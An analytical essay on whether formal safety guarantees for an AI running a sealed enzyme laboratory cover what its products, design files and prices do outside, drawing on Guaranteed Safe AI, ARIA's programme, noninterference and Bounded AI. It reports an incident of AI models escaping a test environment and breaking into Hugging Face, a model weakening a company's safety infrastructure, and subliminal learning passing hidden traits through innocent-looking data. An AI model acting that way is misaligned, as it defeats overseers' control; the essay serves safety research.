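# Downstream effects of outputs from AI systems confined to bounded domains

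## Background: safety guarantees and AI confined to one domain

Suppose an AI system runs a sealed, automated laboratory, where it designs, makes and sells an industrial enzyme. Suppose also that engineers can model the laboratory well enough to prove that nothing dangerous will happen inside. Must the proof also cover the effects that the enzyme, its design files and its price have outside the laboratory? If so, in what sense is the laboratory a closed setting?

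The question comes from a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate. Developers question a model, attack it and fix the faults they find, but a clean result gives little evidence about inputs that nobody tried. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users still got around its precautions within a day of its release. Regulators require the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants to show that the risk is below a stated level. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same requirement for AI systems that could do comparable damage.

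### Three components and a definition

The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the possible effects of the AI system's actions. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, and the system may act only on what the verifier has approved. In the example laboratory, the world model would describe the reactors, pumps and robot arms and the chemistry in the vessels. The specification might say that no vessel ever exceeds a certain pressure. The verifier would have to show that this holds whatever the AI commands.

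The guarantee is the verifier's result. The strongest kind is a proof that covers every possible input. The next strongest is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, followed by an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct as the computation continues.

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

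For a bounded domain (a setting with stated limits, such as one laboratory or one power grid), almost everything depends on that requirement about future effects. The requirement sets no limit on place or time, but it covers only what is "relevant", and that depends on what the specification mentions. If the specification mentions only pressure in the vessels, the model may leave out what the enzyme later does in a river, and the laboratory can still satisfy the requirement. If the specification mentions harm to people, wherever they are, the model has to include the enzyme's effects in the river. The criterion about society's view of risk favours the wider reading, since the public has little reason to care whether an injury happens inside or outside the laboratory. But the definition includes no rule for how far a specification has to reach.

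The formal version, in an appendix, makes the dependence plain. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next. A specification ψ gives each pair of a policy π (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the value falls in a permitted range. If S lists only temperatures, pressures and stock levels, then no element of S is a poisoned river, and no proof about S has any bearing on one.

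A guarantee can also fail because the model is wrong about the things it does include. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof covers only the property it states, under the assumptions and simplifications of its model, and applies to the deployed system only as far as that system matches the formal description. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% after a hundred steps and about 37% after a thousand. Advocates therefore prefer short horizons, with a fresh verification at the end of each. A laboratory can work that way, but it is harder to re-verify an enzyme frequently once it is in use elsewhere.

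### Outputs and outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier needs a world model to check how a system's inputs relate to outcomes in the world. Without one, it can check only how the inputs relate to the system's outputs. That is enough for some useful properties, such as an image classifier keeping its answer when someone slightly alters the picture. But *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, held that specifications limited to inputs and outputs cannot express any kind of physical safety. For example, whether a command to open a valve is safe depends on what is behind the valve.

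In a bounded domain, the distinction between output and outcome specifications depends on whose output is meant. The AI system's own output is the command to the valve, while the laboratory's output is a drum of enzyme. Here, an output is anything that leaves the domain across its boundary with permission, such as the drum, the design file, a published finding or a price. The boundary is the set of points where matter, energy, information or money passes between the domain and the rest of the world. An output specification states what the verifier can check about an output before it leaves, for instance that the drum holds this protein, at this purity, and no living cells. An outcome specification concerns what happens outside the domain afterwards, for instance that no worker at the customer's factory falls ill from the dust.

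A specification can therefore be about outcomes in the sense Dalrymple and colleagues intended and still cover only what happens inside the laboratory. "No vessel bursts" is an outcome of the valve command, and verifying it requires a world model, but it does not concern the customer's workers.

Output specifications are much easier to check than outcome specifications, but somebody has to know which measurable property of the drum keeps the workers well, and that knowledge comes from outside the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, they say that the harm done by a chatbot's advice may depend on all sorts of facts about the world. An outcome specification for the enzyme would require adding human bodies and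 a factory's working practices to a model of some vessels and pumps.

### Models that are right without being exact

A world model does not have to be complete. Much of the case for feasibility rests on overapproximation, which means using a model that allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. Anything the verifier proves safe in such a model is also safe in reality. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a small example in which a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50, not whether it will be 20 or 45. If that bound is correct and the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, then the equipment is safe.

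The drawback is that the verifier will reject some harmless things. Ammann's larger example is a guarantee that a given virus cannot infect a human. Simulating a whole body is infeasible, but one could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. That test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

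Overapproximation often relies on nondeterminism, allowing a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Suppose a technician may open a hatch at any moment, or never. A probabilistic model would need an estimate of how often this happens, whereas a nondeterministic model includes every case and the verifier has to show that the laboratory is safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in general this way, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable can't be expected. Dalrymple also argues that some sets of possibilities have no probability measure, or even a natural way to treat them as equally likely. The formal definition allows both kinds of uncertainty, with Δ standing for probability distributions and the P in front of it for a set of them.

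How widely this applies is disputed. One critic of the paper attended the workshop that produced its first draft and was offered co-authorship, but does not believe its core claims.

The critic finds it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up the modelling, with human experts still auditing the result. The method looks plausible inside the example laboratory, where few enough things can happen. But customers could use an enzyme in many ways, and if a few of those are disastrous, a verifier that has to clear every possible use will not approve any enzyme.

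### Why advocates choose bounded domains

Engineers understand some settings well enough to write world models by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the surroundings in such cases as "known or controllable" and cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. For an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, they doubt that a handwritten model can be accurate enough and propose using machine learning to help build it. They also expect a single system to combine strong models of its engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings.

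Ammann draws the line in much the same place. The approach suits domains with a solid scientific basis that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, and the examples are electrical grids, supply chains and research and development processes. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Nor does it suit problems that turn on what particular people do, unless the law of large numbers smooths their actions out. (A grid operator has to forecast the evening peak, and can ignore when any one household boils a kettle.)

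Designers can also change a setting until it fits the model. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, stressed in a comment on Ammann's reply that the task is to design systems that merit high confidence, much as chip engineers follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. In the laboratory this would mean sealing the vessels, standardising the raw materials and keeping people out, each of which removes something the model would otherwise have to include. The laboratory's designers cannot make such changes to a customer's factory.

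While the system runs, a monitor can compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. Ammann describes a version with two controllers, in which the advanced one stays in charge only while the plant remains in a condition from which the simple one could return it to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds relative to a model and the monitor checks that model. The critic approved of monitoring but went too far in thinking that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring requires sensors in the right places and a fallback, and for a drum of enzyme already sold, the nearest equivalent is a product recall.

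The same critic also complained that advocates talk about "well-understood closed domains" when they defend feasibility but about near-future AI in general when they argue for importance. Ammann had already argued in a reply that many narrow applications, all built with the same workflow, could add up to wide coverage, and that securing infrastructure would be valuable in itself. This is a fair answer about importance, but it leaves "closed" undefined, and the word has several senses. Using many narrow applications also creates more boundaries between domains, since the output of one verified domain is often the input of the next.

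### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, adopted the idea for its Safeguarded AI programme. The first thesis appeared in February 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed specifications, with proofs obtained before deployment. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, and suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and running mobile networks. A suitable problem had to be known and predictable in principle, and difficult mostly because it had many components.

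The larger, political hope was that a working example would persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside arrangements that carry quantitative guarantees. The thesis also addressed how far specifications should reach. It sketched some that compare outcomes with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, and models that link one domain to another, but said that specifications during the programme should focus particularly on harm "caused from within the system itself".

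*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025 and that the programme had £59 million in backing. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the strand that was to train specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that each recent frontier model had exceeded expectations, so many of the relevant capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA would instead expand the mathematical toolkit, which was meant for controlling physical systems, to also cover software and hardware verification, where feedback comes faster.

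The agency then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid advances in AI had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use systems might stay out of open circulation. Ammann took over as director, and the second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It describes two shifts. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification because of the pace of AI progress, and it would work on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

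Cybersecurity came first because the need was urgent and formal verification had already worked there. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the work of proving software correct, which increases sharply with the size of the software. AI may now remove that obstacle. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Energy, supply chains, industrial processes and medical devices remain later targets in the thesis, for when the tools mature.

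None of these reasons was a failed attempt to model a grid or a supply chain. ARIA let the existing application projects run to completion, and the team on one of them interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The change of course is therefore weak evidence about whether safety guarantees are possible in a bounded physical domain. It is more relevant to the strategy behind confinement, because confining one AI system to a laboratory limits only that system when comparable ones are openly available.

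## What it means for a domain to be closed

People may call a laboratory closed because its doors lock, because engineers know everything that goes in, or because nothing that happens there could hurt anyone elsewhere. A safety proof may depend on only one of these conditions.

This domain is a single windowless building that holds reactors, pumps, robot arms, a freezer of cell stocks and the AI system that controls them. Sugar, salts and water come in through a hatch, where an instrument analyses each batch before a robot takes it. Electricity comes in by cable, and orders arrive over a data link as forms with a few fixed fields. Drums of purified enzyme and sterilised waste go out, as do technical findings, a price list and design files. The design files contain the enzyme's sequence and production recipe, and other manufacturers can license them. The company's staff decide what may leave,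 and a dispatch desk applies their rules.

### Five senses of the word

| Sense of "closed" | What it requires | The example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nobody and nothing crosses the boundary without permission | Closed, if the locks and filters work |
| Modelling | The world model covers everything that enters | Closed, if the hatch rejects whatever the model leaves out |
| Reach | The AI system can act directly only on things inside | Closed |
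| Information | No information flows out | Open |
| Consequence | Nothing that flows out matters to safety | Open, until someone shows otherwise |

A domain can be closed by permission however much traffic crosses its boundary, as a port with perfect customs control would be. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require this kind of closure, because their approach is neutral about which containment methods a developer uses.

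The proof depends on a model that allows for every batch of sugar that could get past the instrument at the hatch, so that instrument is part of the safety argument. If a contaminated batch brings in a compound that the model omits, the proof no longer applies to what is in the vessel. Engineers can write this limit into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for physics-based models, where the specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate.

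Whether a domain is closed in reach depends on what "directly" means. Suppose an effect is direct if it happens without any person or machine outside the laboratory having to do anything. The AI can then act directly on a valve but not on a customer's mixing tank, because a driver has to collect the drum and a worker has to open it. But if a customer's purchasing software places an order whenever the price falls below a threshold, the AI can start production at a distant factory by lowering the price. This effect still counts as indirect, even though no person has to act, which suggests that closure in reach becomes less useful as customers automate.

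The laboratory is open to information. The design file consists entirely of information, a chemist with the right equipment can work out the protein's sequence from the contents of a drum, and competitors can learn a little about costs from the price.

Consequence is harder to judge because it concerns the world outside, so inspecting the laboratory is not enough. Enzyme dust might make workers ill. The design file might help somebody produce a different and more dangerous protein. A very low price might drive out the only other supplier. All of these risks may be negligible, but establishing that would require studying factories, proteins and markets. The laboratory can therefore be closed in permission, modelling and reach while remaining open in information and consequence, and the engineers' work to achieve the first three does not change the other two.

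### Why the proof can ignore the outside world

A little notation shows why such a laboratory is attractive to verify. Let X stand for the variables inside, such as temperatures, pressures and stocks. Let Y be whatever crosses the boundary outward, and Z the state of the world outside. At each step t the AI chooses an action aₜ on the basis of Xₜ. Leaving chance aside, the rest follows three rules:

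Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, aₜ)

Yₜ = g(Xₜ, aₜ)

Zₜ₊₁ = h(Zₜ, Yₜ)

Z does not appear in the first two rules. Two outside worlds might respond to the laboratory's outputs differently, one by the rule h and the other by a rule h′. If the laboratory starts in the same state X₀ in both, the AI takes the same first action, so the output Y₀ and the next state X₁ are also the same. Repeating the argument step by step shows that the whole history of X and Y is identical in the two worlds. So if the verifier proves a statement about X and Y alone, the statement holds whatever the outside world does, and the verifier needs no model of customers, rivers or markets.

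By the same reasoning, the proof cannot establish whether the enzyme's dust is harmless. Let h describe a world in which the dust is harmless, and h′ one in which it damages the lungs of anyone who breathes it. Everything the verifier examined is identical in both, so nothing it proved can distinguish them. A claim about workers' lungs is a claim about Z, and it follows only with an extra premise about h, such as a safe limit for fine dust in the drum. A faster verifier or a more detailed model of the reactors would not supply that premise.

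The assumption that Z never acts on X is too strict, since sugar, electricity and orders all come from outside. One can relax it by adding an input wₜ to the first two rules and proving the statement for every sequence of inputs in some permitted set. Different inputs may produce different histories, but the proof covers them all. This is again closure by modelling, and it fails if an output changes the outside world enough to produce inputs beyond the permitted set. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and an earlier safety assessment might then no longer hold.

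### Noninterference

Computer security has an exact version of the requirement that no information flows out, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. As Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. The typical worry was that a user with access to secret files, or a malicious program running with that user's rights, might signal to someone without clearance.

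The formal definition works by deleting and comparing. Call the cleared users High and the uncleared users Low. Take any history of inputs, tr, and let purge(tr) be the same history with all of High's inputs removed. The system is noninterfering if, for every history tr and every next input c,

Output_Low(tr, c) = Output_Low(purge(tr), c),

where Output_Low is what Low sees. As Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, points out, mathematicians use the same device to define a function that does not depend on one of its variables.

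In the laboratory, let the AI be High and the customers Low. Purging the history deletes every command the AI gave, and the definition requires that the customers still receive exactly what they receive now. But without those commands there would be no enzyme, no design file and no price. If the AI's work makes any difference to what a customer receives, the two sides of the equation differ for at least one history, which is enough to violate the definition. An AI that is useful to people outside through what it sends them therefore interferes with them. A domain can avoid this if its benefits stay inside, as with a life-support system in a sealed habitat.

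Much simpler systems also fail the test. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers give password checking, the purchase of information and spreadsheet calculations as examples of programs that seem secure but release something secret. When a login screen rejects a guess, the guesser learns that the password is something else. Even a refusal can reveal information. Ryan describes a computer that will not let an uncleared user create a file because a secret file already has that name. The user then knows that the secret file exists. The laboratory would likewise reveal another customer's reservation if it gave that as its reason for turning down an order for a new enzyme.

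Noninterference is stricter than the phrase "no information flows out" suggests. Ryan stresses that it rules out causal flows, whether or not anyone can learn from them. An encrypted message depends on the secret text, so sending one violates noninterference even if nobody can break the code. This strictness is a nuisance for security engineers, but it is the right standard for the laboratory because a drum of enzyme can injure people who learn nothing from it. A laboratory that satisfied noninterference towards everyone outside would also be closed in consequence, since nothing its AI did could affect them.

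That holds only if the model includes every way the laboratory affects the outside. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among its implicit assumptions that outputs are the only way to get information from the system. A real building also gives off heat, noise and smells.

Noninterference is also hard to monitor. An engineer can check that no vessel exceeded its pressure limit by reading the log of a single run. But noninterference also depends on what would have happened after other inputs, so an engineer cannot establish it from any single log. Ryan explains that it is a property of the whole set of possible behaviours. A monitor that checks sensor readings against the model therefore could not certify that a laboratory leaks nothing.

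The definition can also be applied in the opposite direction. If the outside world is High and the laboratory is Low, noninterference means that nothing outside can affect what happens inside, which is the assumption that kept Z out of the rules for X and Y. Security engineers would call this integrity, as opposed to secrecy. Ryan describes how Biba designed an early integrity model by inverting the two rules of a well-known secrecy model. A bounded domain does not need secrecy, but the proof about it depends on a good deal of integrity. Perfect integrity is rare. Ryan notes that even devices built to pass data in one direction need some control signals in the other, for instance to stop a buffer from overflowing. Similarly, the laboratory's dispatch desk has to know whether anyone has collected the last drum.

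### Outputs and escapes

Noninterference does not distinguish between a drum that the laboratory sold and one that somebody stole. Distinguishing them requires a rule that allows some routes and forbids the rest. Rushby's "channel control" is such a rule, and the standard example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages enter the device as plain text. The body of each message must pass through the cipher, while the address bypasses it because the network's switches must read the address. Nothing may reach the network by any other route.

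In such a policy, permission does not carry over from one link to the next. The plain-text side may influence the cipher and the cipher may influence the network, but the plain-text side may not influence the network directly. Deciding whether an influence was legitimate requires checking the whole sequence of later actions to see whether the cipher or the bypass acted in between. This was surprisingly hard to formalise. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, as they recognised. Another early method was to remove the permitted channels and prove that the remaining parts were isolated, but Rushby reports that it had a subtle flaw. So a proof that the laboratory is sealed when the dispatch desk is walled up would not by itself show that it is sealed when the desk is working.

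The dispatch desk is the laboratory's equivalent of the cipher. An effect on the outside world comes from an output if it passes through the desk with approval, and from an escape if it gets out any other way. Fortune (2026) reported a clear case of escape in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stronger isolation helps prevent escapes but does nothing about outputs, which are let out deliberately. Channel control doesn't help with outputs either, since it requires only that everything go through the desk. Rushby notes that specifying what the mediating components must do is "a separate problem".

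A permitted output can still be harmful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside assessment of a safety argument by Google DeepMind, cites two software accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved an AI system or an intruder. Each company released the harmful change through a privileged channel it used for normal business, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. The analogy to the enzyme is limited because both failures were apparent almost at once and had an obvious source, while harm from a drum of enzyme might take years to appear and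 be difficult to trace.

### Bounded AI and the example of AlphaFold

*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025), a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, tries to cover both sides of the boundary. It describes AI systems that would be very capable within one domain and too limited elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz hopes these systems could provide much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence, and so weaken the case for building it.

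The proposal sorts a system's effects in a table. One row is for effects inside the domain and the other for effects outside it. The columns record whether the effects are bounded and whether people can interrupt them. A system counts as a Bounded AI if the four entries are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. For the example laboratory, they might read:

| | Are the effects bounded? | Can people interrupt them? |
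|---|---|---|
| Inside | Yes, within the pressures, temperatures and volumes that the verifier allows | Yes, an operator can close the valves and cut the power |
| Outside | Unknown without knowledge of customers, rivers and markets | In part: the company can recall drums, but not copies of a design file |

Mateusz wants tighter bounds on outside effects than on inside ones, since people usually have less control over the outside world. It should therefore be effectively impossible for inside effects to "diffuse" outward, either because a boundary stops them or because there is no interface for them to pass through. This makes sense for heat, microbes and stray commands, but it can't be right for the enzyme, an inside effect that the laboratory exists to send out.

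Interruption is meant as a backup where the bounds are uncertain. It relies on people noticing an effect before it becomes unacceptable and still being able to stop it. A slow-developing lung disease might go unnoticed for too long, and noticing the danger is of little use once strangers have copied a design file.

The post's example of an existing system that fits the description is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Mateusz argues that it could remove bottlenecks in biological research and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. If we take AlphaFold's domain to be the computer it runs on, it is closed in reach, because it can only return a prediction. But almost all of its value lies outside that computer, since the program is meant to produce predictions that biologists anywhere can use to look for a drug or redesign an enzyme. Its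 effects therefore spread about as widely as they could.

If the domain is instead biological research as a whole, the biologists are inside it and much less crosses the boundary. But Mateusz also requires that people know a domain well enough to be sure that the effects are bounded or interruptible, and nobody knows all of biology that well. The post lists medical research as a high-risk domain, meaning one where the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage.

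AlphaFold may still qualify, because by "unacceptable damage" Mateusz mainly means catastrophe, and turning a predicted shape into anything at all takes people, equipment and much further work. This argument is plausible, but it has little to do with boundaries. It concerns what AlphaFold's outputs can do in the world, and so closure in consequence, up to some threshold of harm. The words "on its own" also exclude whatever people do with the predictions. Mateusz relates Bounded AI to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 idea of "Tool AI", which has no big effects on the world unless a human who is aware of them acts on its advice. AlphaFold fits that idea better than it fits the ban on diffusion. The ban could be dropped without much loss, because the definition of a Bounded AI requires a limit on damage, and an effect can spread widely without causing damage.

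Another of the post's examples already filters what leaves the domain. In a thought experiment that Mateusz calls "Sumerian Containment", and does not necessarily consider serious, an AI scientist knows only Sumerian. A second AI reports on its work and lets through only texts relevant to a narrow field, such as the design of medicines. This is channel control, but the second AI checks for relevance, and the recipe for a dangerous drug is relevant to the design of medicines.

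### The limits of "internal deployment"

Companies often draw the boundary around an organisation, without a physical barrier. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and stated that the argument applied to "internal deployment".

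The six external reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, but they could not establish what "internal" covered. They inferred that Google DeepMind's employees might use the model, because the safety case discussed threats from using it in AI research and safety work. They found no full account of which teams would use it, for what purposes or under what oversight. It was also unclear whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search, Gmail, Maps and a cloud computing business.

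How one reads "internal deployment" affects how strong the safety case has to be. The reviewers judged the stakes by the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it and the chance of controlling it. If a few researchers use the model for experiments, exposure may be low. If it is used across Google, it may contribute to systems that much of the world relies on. In both cases the model could be closed by permission, with only employees able to log in, but in the second its outputs could still reach anyone with an Android phone.

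The reviewers also could not tell exactly what was being deployed. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or it might include the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it. Mateusz argues that effects generally depend on the whole system, and that a model may gain capabilities when developers build it into an agent. A boundary drawn around the model alone would not cover those added capabilities.

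An internal deployment can also have effects that stay within the company for a long time. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens the company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. If the domain is defined as the period when the first model is in use, the later model is outside it, even if both run in the same building.

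The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a research exercise, which limits their criticism. The company may have had clearer boundaries than it published. The reviewers recommend that anyone assessing a safety case obtain a model of the environment where the system will be deployed. For the example laboratory, that would mean a building plan with every crossing point marked and a list of who receives what leaves through each one.

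## How products, designs, data and findings cause effects outside

A list of who receives what from the laboratory covers only the first transfer. A customer may resell a drum, mix its contents with something else or store it for ten years, and a licensee can do much more with a design file.

An output can cause harm outside the AI system's domain in five ways. Customers may use it as its makers intended, and that use may be harmful. It may have a defect that nobody notices until much later. People may copy it many times, so that a small risk in each copy adds up. It may be harmless alone but harmful in combination with something else. Or someone may use it for a purpose its makers did not intend. Several of these can happen at once. For example, anyone who copies a design file also copies its defects.

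### Used as intended

On this route, the output is what its makers believed it to be and the customer does nothing wrong. The best-known example is the gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Human chemists developed them, so they are only an analogy for an AI system's output.

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which poisoned people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley of General Motors led a search for a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable. In 1930 he showed the American Chemical Society that a CFC had both properties by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers then used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans.

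CFCs hardly react with anything, so they survive in the lower atmosphere for decades and slowly drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than forty years after Midgley's demonstration. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase down CFCs.

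CFCs met the output specification "not toxic and not flammable", which a chemist can check by testing a sample before the gas leaves the factory. Stricter tests of the same two properties would have made no difference, because the inertness that made the gas safe in a kitchen also allowed it to reach the stratosphere. The specification lacked a limit on how long the gas persists in the air, and nobody in 1930 had a reason to include one. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight forms and destroys ozone that same year. Midgley's demonstration, in which the gas put out a candle, would have had the same result even if chlorine did not destroy ozone.

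The CFC case is limited as evidence. Nobody had tried to prove that CFCs were safe for the atmosphere, and regulators now ask how long a new chemical persists. The case is also famous because CFCs did so much damage. Many other products passed the tests of their day and did no comparable damage, so the case shows that outputs can cause harm in this way, but not how often they do.

### Defects that show late

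A defect is different because the output is not what its makers believed it to be. The laboratory's recipe might contain an error that has no effect in its own small reactors but lets a contaminant build up in a licensee's much larger tanks. The error is already present when the recipe leaves the laboratory, but the first person to discover it may be a worker at the licensee's factory.

Encryption methods are also designs, and some of those in use today had a fault that went unnoticed for a long time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every product that relied on the affected methods had them from the start. This is again an analogy,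 since people designed the methods and AI was involved only in finding the weaknesses.

Cryptographers trust a method once it has survived many attempts to break it. A proof that software keeps messages secret usually assumes that an attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem. If that assumption is false, the messages are not safe even though the proof is correct. An error in the laboratory's world model would undermine its guarantee in the same way, and might be discovered only after thousands of drums had left.

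Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the companies, the newer standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

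Replacing a widely used design takes years. An executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

Some of the damage cannot be repaired even then. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A company that replaces its software still cannot re-encrypt messages that someone has already copied. Similarly, recalling the enzyme would not help a worker who had already inhaled the dust.

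Makers can prepare for defects by making an output easier to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the agency's call for "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that their operators can swap one cryptographic method for another. The equivalent for the laboratory would be to keep batch numbers and a list of customers. Liability for defects may give makers a reason to take such measures, which have the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict what the defect will be.

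### Copied

Suppose that the laboratory sells 10,000 drums and that each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. A given drum causes none with probability 0.99999, so the chance that at least one drum does serious harm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. With 100,000 drums the chance is about 63%, and with a million it is a near certainty. To keep it below 1% for 10,000 drums, the laboratory would have to reduce the risk from each drum to about one in a million.

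That calculation depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the engineers are 99% sure the enzyme is harmless, but there is a 1% chance that all the drums share a flaw, which would give each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The average risk per drum is still 1 in 100,000. But the chance of at least one serious harm is now only about 1%, and if the flaw exists, the laboratory should expect about ten. For the same average risk, a shared flaw makes it less likely that any harm occurs, but more harms occur when it does. The computers that crashed after the faulty CrowdStrike update, for example, had all received the same file.

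A specification that limits the average risk per drum does not distinguish between these two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which distinguishes them by setting a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. A regulator could use one to tolerate an occasional injury while demanding much stronger evidence that ten people won't be injured at once. But the curve applies to events from all drums combined, so the laboratory would have to know how many drums there are.

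The company does know how many drums it ships. The chance that at least one causes serious harm is at most the number of drums multiplied by the risk from each, or 10% here, whether or not the risks are independent. The company can therefore cap the total risk by limiting production, and the dispatch desk can enforce the limit by counting drums.

There is no limit on how many drums of enzyme can be made from a design file. Each licensee can make as many as it likes, and a leaked file can spread to people the company has never heard of. So even if the laboratory could prove a limit on the risk from each drum, it could not infer a limit on the total risk from the design file.

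CFCs fit neither calculation. Each aerosol can made a tiny but practically certain contribution to the damage, rather than having a small chance of destroying the ozone layer. The harm depended on the sum of the contributions from all producers, so no limit on one factory's output would have prevented the harm while other factories went on producing.

### Combined with other things

Two outputs may each pass every test and still be harmful together. Household bleach and ammonia are the usual example, and a list of dangerous mixtures handles such known cases reasonably well. Preventing harm is much harder when nobody knows which combinations are dangerous, and recent experiments on training data for AI models have found combinations that few people would have expected.

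In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the lists, and it also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned owls and a person reading them would find nothing wrong. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model.

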